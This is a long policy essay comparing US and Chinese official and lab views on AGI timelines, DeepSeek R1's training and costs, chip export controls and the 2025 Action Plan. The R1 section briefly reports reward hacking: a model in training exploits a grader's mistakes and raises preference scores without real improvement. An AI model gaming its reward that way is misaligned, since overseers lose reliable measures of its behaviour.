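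This view helps explain why DeepSeek published its models. Liang thought the company lost nothing by publishing, since its real advantage was a team that kept learning. Talented researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work, and openness earned the company respect. He also wanted small developers to be able to use large models cheaply, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. His other reason was patriotic. He said Chinese firms had made money from other people's inventions for 30 years, and it was time for China to contribute some of its own. The government wanted this too. In 2017 the State Council had complained that China lacked major original results.

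Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its real difficulty was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. DeepSeek worked on efficiency partly to close this gap. Its version 2 model, released in May 2024, cost users about a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said that DeepSeek still made a small profit on it.

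### How far DeepSeek stood from the state

DeepSeek could ignore investors and officials because High-Flyer funded it. The fund managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021 and that year, before the American controls, spent a billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang talked to venture capitalists in 2023 but found that they wanted products and a quick way to cash out. By mid-2024 he had no plans to raise money. DeepSeek took its first outside investment only in May 2026, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*.

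Liang's contact with national leaders also came late. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him at a government symposium in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model, looking conspicuously young among officials, academics and the heads of state-owned companies. The state had power over him throughout. Chinese companies needed a licence to offer a chatbot to the public, and Baidu, the search company, had to wait months in 2023 for regulators to finish the rules and approve its chatbot. But neither interview contains any sign that anyone in government had asked Liang to build AGI or was paying him to.

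### Other founders

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI sounded more like an American lab head. He had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and had worked at Google and Meta, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* he said that in 70 or 80 years of AI research only scaling had truly worked, and he expected to reach models trained with 10²⁶ calculations within a year. But in March 2024 he said he cared about changing the world over "the next ten to twenty years" (Tech Buzz China, 2026), a longer horizon than that of people who expect AI to transform everything by 2030.

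In a 2024 talk called *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Zhipu AI founder Tang Jie said his company was researching superintelligence and how to control it. Zhipu and Moonshot had both raised money from large Chinese technology companies, so their founders had the same reason as Sam Altman to describe a grand goal.

Others in the industry were doubtful. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the best AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to get there. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI, called AGI decades or centuries away in 2018. By December 2024 he expected it in about seven years, according to *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024). Yet Lee was moving his company away from building the largest models and towards cheap ones for applications, perhaps because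 01.AI could not afford to act on his forecast.

### Did Beijing believe in AGI?

China analysts disagree about how to read the government's record in these years. ChinaTalk's debate ends in favour of the Skeptic, who sees no central project and no clear evidence that any senior policymaker believed in short timelines. Big American companies were spending far more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each made capital investments of between $52 billion and $78 billion in 2024, while no major Chinese AI start-up except DeepSeek had a valuation above $3.3 billion. The Politburo's study sessions also support the Skeptic's view. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that the April 2025 session on AI was the first on the subject since 2018, so the Politburo held none on AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

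The Believer answers that American export controls, rather than a lack of interest, kept China from building clusters of 100,000 chips. But by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, and scattered them among small data centres that were often half idle. Scattering the chips is good evidence against a secret crash programme, because a government running one could have ordered them pooled. It is much weaker evidence about what the labs believed, since Liang and Yang had no power to take other companies' chips.

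The best evidence on the other side is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city government and two national ministries helped set up in 2020. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes a lab whose sole mission is AGI, with room for 1,000 staff. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, told state bodies that the project mattered as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CSET treats this as a reason for Washington to pay closer attention.

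Zhu was a scientist appealing to his sponsors, though, and there is no evidence that they accepted the comparison. He also rejects large language models as misguided and too expensive, and wants AI to learn common sense from small amounts of data. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring similar alternatives. These institutes show that parts of the Chinese state wanted AGI well before ChatGPT, but not that they expected it soon. A government that expected language models to reach AGI within a few years would have been unlikely to choose a man who thought them a dead end to run its flagship AGI institute.

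The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the broadest case that the leadership was aiming at AGI. It traces the goal from the 2017 plan, through a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists into the "uncharted zones" of AI, to local programmes. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI and helped to run a contest with more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies. Jamestown's most useful argument is that Beijing sees frontier research and adoption across the economy as supporting each other, so plans to use AI in factories and hospitals do not prove that it is indifferent to AGI. But Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and it relies heavily on translating 通用人工智能 as AGI wherever the words appear. The Anhui contest was also billed in its title as a competition in applications of general AI.

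The sceptics are right about timelines, at least on the public evidence, though China's government did have some interest in AGI as a distant research goal, as the other side argues. American Affairs suggests that the central government had not settled on one view of AI and was letting several approaches proceed. That explanation fits the record up to 2024 better than a hidden race to AGI or a firm decision not to race.

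### The American and Chinese gaps at the end of 2024

By then, officials in Washington had come fairly close to the labs' views on timelines, but they still differed widely on takeoff because most had not absorbed the argument that a short lead might be decisive.

Chinese labs and their government differed mainly about what AI was for. Founders openly said they wanted AGI, while officials wanted better factories and public services, and gave dates for industrial output but none for AGI. They had less to disagree about on takeoff, since Liang, the founder who spoke most plainly about AGI, expected neither a sudden jump nor a permanent winner. Chinese founders also had less opportunity than American ones to change officials' minds. Jake Sullivan had met the head of every American frontier lab, whereas Liang was still almost unknown to the public, and the only government policy he had complained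 about was the American ban on chip exports to China.

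## January 2025: DeepSeek R1 changes minds in both capitals

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1. The model solved hard mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, the best model OpenAI then offered to the public. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it made the model. Within a week, R1 had set off a fall in Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in Wall Street's history. DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting with Xi Jinping less than a month after the release.

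### How R1 learned to reason

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then usually train it on good answers written by people. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human examples would limit what a model could discover, so they first built a version called R1-Zero without them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3, a model the company had released the month before. The training repeated five steps:

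1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition mathematics question or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
3. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for following the format.
4. The software compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
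5. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in the fourth step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

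The model learns to reason without being shown how, and no one has to grade its work. The researchers also avoided using a second neural network as the grader, because a model in training tends to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, because the model was more often right when it went back over its steps.

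R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers began again from V3 with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions. They trained V3 on these and on 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, then finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Their results compare with V3 and o1 as follows:

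| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, factual knowledge (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 improves greatly on V3 in mathematics and competitive programming, where answers are easy to check. Its gains on real software tasks are modest, which Guo and colleagues attribute to having done little reinforcement learning on them because testing a repair takes so long. They had no reliable automatic check for writing. They stopped training R1 on human preferences after a few hundred rounds because it would otherwise have learned to raise its preference scores without writing better for readers.

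### The six million dollars

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company noted that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and test runs. News reports, including *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), mistakenly applied the figure to R1, putting its training cost at less than $6 million.

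DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the second stage only in a later version of the R1 paper. That stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, so the two stages together cost about $5.9 million.

Gregory Allen, the analyst who had supported Biden's diffusion rule, told the House science committee that comparing this with American firms' development budgets was unfair, because DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before the final run. The comparison also left out the cost of the chips DeepSeek had to own. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the crash, cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report. If it is right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4 per cent of the company's stock, and DeepSeek was much closer in size to an American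 lab than the headlines implied.

Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as people should have expected. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance roughly fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, by enough to halve its expected cost again, so a cost about one eighth of theirs would be normal. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that meant $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

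Amodei had a reason to play down a competitor, so an outside check is useful. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing. The similar chip-hour figures make DeepSeek's account of its final training run credible and give no sign of a secret method that departs from known scaling laws. The calculation doesn't test how good the model was for its cost, so that judgment rests on Amodei's comparison.

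### The market reacts a week late

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, from $142.62 at the close on Friday 24 January to $118.51 at the close on Monday 27 January. The fall erased $593.7 billion of market value, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. American shares as a whole lost more than $1 trillion.

The timing of the fall in US tech stocks is odd, because V3's cost had been public for a month and Amodei thought V3 was more impressive engineering than R1. During that month, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in the United States, according to the Irish Examiner's *DeepSeek AI model sends shockwaves through US tech firms as stocks plunge*. Investors were probably reacting to the attention as much as to the result. R1 also showed users its chain of reasoning, whereas o1 hid most of its own, and Amodei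 suspected that this was one of the main reasons the public noticed R1.

Shareholders feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Amodei found this "baffling", since companies had always spent such savings on training smarter models. Spending plans have since supported his view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion.

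OpenAI and Meta sped up without any government asking them to. Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, while Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*.

### Washington sees a competitor

Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also called it a positive development, because American companies might now get the same results without "spending billions and billions". He seemed to see it as ordinary commercial competition. On the same day he threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Less than a week earlier he had backed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres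 that would need huge numbers of those chips. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer that the two policies were "in clear tension". The threat may have been a bargaining move, but a president who expected superintelligence in two or three years would have had good reason not to make it.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, said that the race would be very competitive and that R1 proved Trump right to cancel Biden's AI safety rules, since China had no such restrictions. Meyer points out that China did have extensive rules for AI companies. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, drew a different conclusion at his Senate hearing and suggested stronger export controls backed by tariffs, as McKay reported in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

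Within days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Their bill concerned Chinese access to users' data, and Congress had treated TikTok in much the same way. Neither bill depended on a view about how fast AI would improve.

### Had the chip controls failed?

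R1 arrived two years and three months after the first chip controls, and critics took it as proof that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less, while costing American companies sales. The V3 report offers some support for this argument. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections to stay within the limit. DeepSeek's engineers then worked hard to hide the delays that slow connections cause.

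But the H800 also showed how weak the early rules had been. American companies could legally sell it to China until October 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models well despite the chip's slower connections. Sam Bresnick of CSET estimated that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent, and expected it to be another year or two before they had a serious effect. DeepSeek itself had named chips as its main constraint.

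Amodei defended the controls by arguing that a country could smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands of chips, worth about $1 billion, but could not hide the purchase of millions. The controls could therefore fail to stop R1 and still stop what he was worried about. His argument is reasonable, and it also means that no model trained on tens of thousands of chips could have counted against his view.

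He wrote in the essay that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He worried that if China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead militarily by directing more of its talent and industry to weapons. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have it for a time, and because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Only chip controls, he argued, could determine which of these outcomes occurred.

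In his interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead, one that had little to do with dominance. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, neither could pause. He did not think the arguments about AI's dangers were yet strong enough to make two rival powers stop, and he told people who wanted a pause to find better evidence first. So in early 2025, his belief in fast progress led him to want America both to race and to have room to slow down later.

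He has not changed his mind about chips. When the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 to China, he compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a later essay about possible worlds in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale copying of American models' outputs.

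### OpenAI asks for help

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, which Trump's advisers were then drafting. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that America was approaching AGI and that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He considered R1 at best equal to several American models, and thought it mattered mainly because it showed how close the competition had become.

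The submission makes some of the claims used in arguments for a fast takeoff. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold every year, and that the time needed to improve a model kept shrinking. Unlike Anthropic in its own submission that month, he gave no timeline and did not mention AI doing AI research.

OpenAI mostly wanted help with its business. It asked for protection from state AI laws (legislators had proposed 781 that year) and for permission to train on copyrighted work. It wanted federal support for building data centres and faster government adoption of AI. It also wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one, with no cap on how many chips they could buy. Lehane wrote of "winning diffusion" and recommended thinking about export policy in terms of market size. An official who thought about AI mainly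 in terms of adoption could have accepted nearly all of these requests without believing in AGI.

Lehane also described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled". The claim of state control is partly fair, since Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data, but the claim of subsidy does not fit what is known of DeepSeek's funding, which came from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. His description made the race look more state-driven than the evidence justified. Three days after the letter, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that OpenAI thought America's advantage was shrinking.

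### Beijing sees a success

The Chinese leadership took an interest in Liang before American investors did. Liang attended Premier Li Qiang's symposium on 20 January, the day R1 came out, which was held to collect comments on the government's annual work report. Officials must have chosen him because of DeepSeek's earlier models. Li used such meetings to consult people from many fields, and an invitation was a sign of esteem rather than the start of a programme.

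On 17 February Liang was in the audience when Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Xi wanted to restore confidence in private business after several years of harsh regulation and slow growth. DeepSeek was useful to him as proof that a private Chinese company could match American companies despite US export controls, which did not depend on any forecast about AI.

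The Chinese government then became more protective of the country's AI researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of February that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. In March the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. Such limits treat AI researchers as a strategic asset, though China has long applied similar ones to officials and to staff in sensitive industries.

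Local governments moved even faster. Within weeks, cities including Shenzhen and Guangzhou had installed DeepSeek's models on their official computer systems. Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "digital employees" for work such as checking documents and directing residents' requests to the right office. Tencent added DeepSeek to its messaging app WeChat, and appliance makers put it in air conditioners. Some of this was fashion, and some was officials showing loyalty to a national success. But the state had also spent eight years telling officials to apply AI to everything, so this response was to be expected.

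The Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April came closest to an official verdict. In the published summary, Xi acknowledged that China still had gaps to close. He called for self-reliance, a national effort on advanced chips and basic software, and a strong focus on applications. He spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and wanted early-warning and emergency-response systems. AI had risen on the leadership's agenda, but Xi gave no date for AGI and did not discuss AI that improves itself. His emphasis on applications prepared the way for the AI+ Initiative, the adoption drive that followed in August.

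### Why R1 supported opposite lessons

R1 was evidence about two separate questions, how fast AI can improve and how long a leader can stay ahead.

R1 supported the case for a fast takeoff. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent took about eight days on 512 chips and cost $202,000 in computing. Amodei said this kind of reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. Guo and colleagues expected machines trained this way to surpass people at any task whose results could be checked automatically and reliably. Much of AI research consists of writing code and tuning algorithms, so their forecast is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement.

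There are reasons for caution. Guo and colleagues thought R1's training brought out ability that V3 already had, so the cheap second stage depended on an expensive first one. Early gains from a new method are also the easiest. Slow tests held back R1's software training, and the same bottleneck could hold back automated research on a larger scale.

R1 supported those who doubted that a lead in AI would last. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, and a much less well-known company matched it four months later. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Guo and colleagues deny having done this deliberately for V3, but they found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it was trained on. Distillation would make a lead even harder to keep, because a leader that sells access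 to its model also helps its rivals catch up.

Amodei answered that imitation was easy only because everyone was still spending little on the second stage. Once that stage cost billions, he expected the country with more chips to pull ahead. The disagreement is over whether a lead rests on ideas, which spread in months, or on chips, which governments can withhold. R1 could not settle this, because neither side had yet spent much on the new method. It also could not show what would happen once AI did most of the research. A four-month lag matters little while progress takes years, but it could be decisive in the fast takeoff that Leopold Aschenbrenner expected.

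Anthropic concluded that progress was on schedule and that America needed to protect its lead with chip controls. OpenAI told Washington that the lead was shrinking and that lighter regulation and more construction would restore it. The White House saw R1 as a warning about competition. Some officials wanted tighter controls in response and others wanted fewer rules at home, but neither group publicly connected R1 to AI that could do its own research.

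Beijing took R1 as evidence that Chinese companies could keep up under sanctions, and that the country should put the model to use while it built its own chips. It restricted researchers' travel but let DeepSeek keep publishing its models for anyone, including Americans, to download. If it had expected the next few months of progress to decide the contest, it would have stopped these releases before restricting travel.

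## 2025: Washington turns to dominance and adoption

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving this and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order for obstacles to it. The new order does not define dominance or mention AGI.

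The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, pointed out that the search covered the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, because Biden's order had called for the memorandum. But Trump left it in force for another 16 months, until he replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls Biden's text outdated and says it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Officials probably did not find that burden heavy, or they would have removed it sooner.

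Vice President JD Vance told other leaders at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Vance also compared AI to the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…*. The comparison suggests that AI will be very important but slow to bring change, since steam power took many decades to transform Britain's economy. In the same speech, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

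On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports, two days before companies had to comply. It had no replacement ready. According to Steptoe, officials said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. Both are reasonable complaints if the aim is to sell AI widely, but neither addresses the danger that a rival might catch up through theft or purchases just before a takeoff.

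In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The body's title has since changed again and now includes "Super Intelligence". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But he kept the centre as the labs' main contact in government and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

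### What became of the 2024 memorandum

Biden's text stayed in force all year, but the new administration treated its provisions very differently:

| Provision | Result in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute to test frontier models, if labs agree | Renamed | CAISI kept the job and also began testing Chinese models |
| A test of whether a model could automate the building of other dangerous models | Dropped from the stated priorities | The Action Plan leaves it out of its list of risks |
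| Classified tests for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers | Kept in outline | CAISI was to work with the expert agencies, without the old deadlines |
| Guidance on social harms | Dropped | Officials were to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal risk guidance |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Kept and enlarged | The preference for clean energy disappeared |
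| Computing power for universities and nonprofits | Kept | The pilot programme continued |
| Faster entry for foreign experts | Left unused | In September Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers |
| Help for labs against spies | Kept | It remained voluntary |
| Use of AI by government agencies | Kept and made central | The White House rewrote the rules for agencies in April |
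| International norms for safe AI | Dropped | Officials opposed "burdensome regulations" in international bodies |

The change to the tests matters most for takeoff, because the dropped test was the one relevant to recursive self-improvement. CAISI could still run it, since the labs had their own reasons to want it, but it was no longer a stated priority. The visa fee also fits poorly with a belief in a short race, because training an American researcher takes years, while hiring an experienced foreign one can take months.

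### What "winning" means in the Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap wide economic and military benefits.

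An ecosystem in this sense includes chips, data centres, models, applications and the countries that use them. Its size depends on sales and users as well as on how capable the best model is. The three men compared the contest to the space race, but named no equivalent of landing on the Moon, and they never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. They did describe AI as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could agree with that description, but could hardly share their view that 2025 was an early stage.

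The advisers argued that AI was held back by slow uptake, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, and not necessarily by a shortage of good models or tools. They proposed industry-specific standards, places where companies could test AI under relaxed rules, and access to frontier language models for every federal employee who could use them. They also wanted the armed forces to compare their adoption of AI regularly with that of rivals. They promised that AI would complement people's work rather than replace it, but also called for studies of job losses and money for rapid retraining.

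It was unclear which country was ahead by this measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in China. But China had more users in total, and in 2024 it had five times as many factory robots as the United States.

Under the export policy, America would sell its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to any country that joined its alliance. It would deny adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The advisers wanted to track chips using location features built into them, and to extend controls to the components of chipmaking machines. They also suggested tariffs on allies who sold China what America would not. These restrictions were stricter than Biden's in places, and would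 suit someone who expected a fast takeoff.

The plan is most ambitious on data centres, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" Officials wanted to exempt many projects from full environmental review, open federal land to builders, keep old power stations running and add new nuclear and geothermal power. On the same day, Trump revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed a week before leaving office, and issued his own. A government could want all this whether it expected takeoff or a very large industry, because most of the benefits would be the same until AI began doing its own research.

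The government also remained interested in frontier risks. The advisers admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. CAISI would evaluate whether American models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, partly because the dangers of these models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the evaluation provisions. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from laboratories that screen their customers. The advisers' stated reason for the control research was that an unpredictable model is hard to use in war. They did not discuss a model that might escape human control.

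The parts of the plan that officials later carried out give some indication of their priorities. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations in August 2026 and counted seven with a finished public product, 54 partly done, nine under way and 33 that could not be checked from public information. CAISI had published several evaluations, and the ones the audit names are all of Chinese models, though some of the testing may have been secret. The audit found no new government-wide system for enforcing DNA screening. Kratsios had told Congress in January 2026 that the plan came down to removing barriers, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, none of which is about frontier risk.

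### David Sacks's case against takeoff

Sacks made the fullest official argument about takeoff in a post on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had hoped would be a bigger advance. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the post, and Marginal Revolution, a blog run by two economists, reprinted it with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

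Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking each other, and models becoming more specialised. He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five strong American companies were competing and none could control the technology, but he warned more than once that this might not last.

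He was right that the leaders were close together, and their unreleased models may have been close too. In July OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced within days of each other that such models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This near tie counts against Anthropic's 2023 prediction to investors that the leading companies of 2025 and 2026 would pull out of reach. It is much weaker evidence against a later takeoff. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another when its AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the second lab reaches the same point, the first will have made progress that would previously have taken 40 months. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the acceleration to begin after AGI, which he dated to 2027, so a tie in 2025 did not contradict him.

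Sacks's better argument was that companies should not be able to leapfrog each other if one is in a rapid takeoff. A lab whose AI was improving itself quickly would be hard to pass, so the frequent changes of leader are good evidence that no lab had reached that stage by August 2025, though they don't show how far away it was. Several labs could also speed up together and keep overtaking each other, which would be a fast takeoff without a single winner.

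The claim about specialisation is the weakest of the three. The models of 2025 had different strengths, but each could write, translate, program and answer questions about science. Sacks's own examples of specialisation include coding and mathematics, two of the skills AI research needs most. A lab could start recursive self-improvement with a model that was excellent at these but poor at conversation.

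He added that AI could not set its own goals, and that people had to prompt it heavily, check its output and repeat the process before they got much value. An AI does not need its own goals to speed up research, because the lab's staff can tell it to build a better model. But checking is a bottleneck. If people have to verify every result, research can go only as fast as they can check. This part of his argument deserved more space than he gave it.

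Sacks had therefore shown that nobody had pulled far ahead yet. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went much further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. One disappointing model release could not prove the idea wrong, and Anthropic's forecast still had more than a year to run.

### What the chip sales imply

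Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with the chip rules of 2023. It was weak at training models but good at running them, because it could read data from its memory faster than the much more powerful H100. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which left the company with billions of dollars' worth of unsellable stock. In July officials said they would grant the licences, nine days before they published a plan that called for denying computing power to adversaries. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's raw computing power, with 25 per cent going to the government.

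Sacks defended such sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. In his words, quoted by Transformer, America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The benefit of this would arrive slowly, as Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia's software and Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, lost sales. The cost would come early, because Chinese labs would have more computing power within months. An official who thought only about these two effects would sell if:

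(gain from keeping Chinese customers) > (chance that the next few years are decisive) × (harm from faster Chinese progress in those years)

If the official thinks the harm would be a hundred times the gain, the sale makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 1 per cent. Amodei put the chance far higher, so he opposed the sales. Someone who expected AI to spread over decades would worry more about losing the customers.

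Officials who thought takeoff was near could still justify selling if they believed the harm would be small, either because Huawei could soon supply the same computing power or because the quantities were too small to matter. Lutnick tied the H20 decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American factories badly needed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person. The administration reversed its H20 policy in three months without any public evidence that officials had changed their minds about AI's future, so trade and lobbying probably explain a good deal of the reversal.

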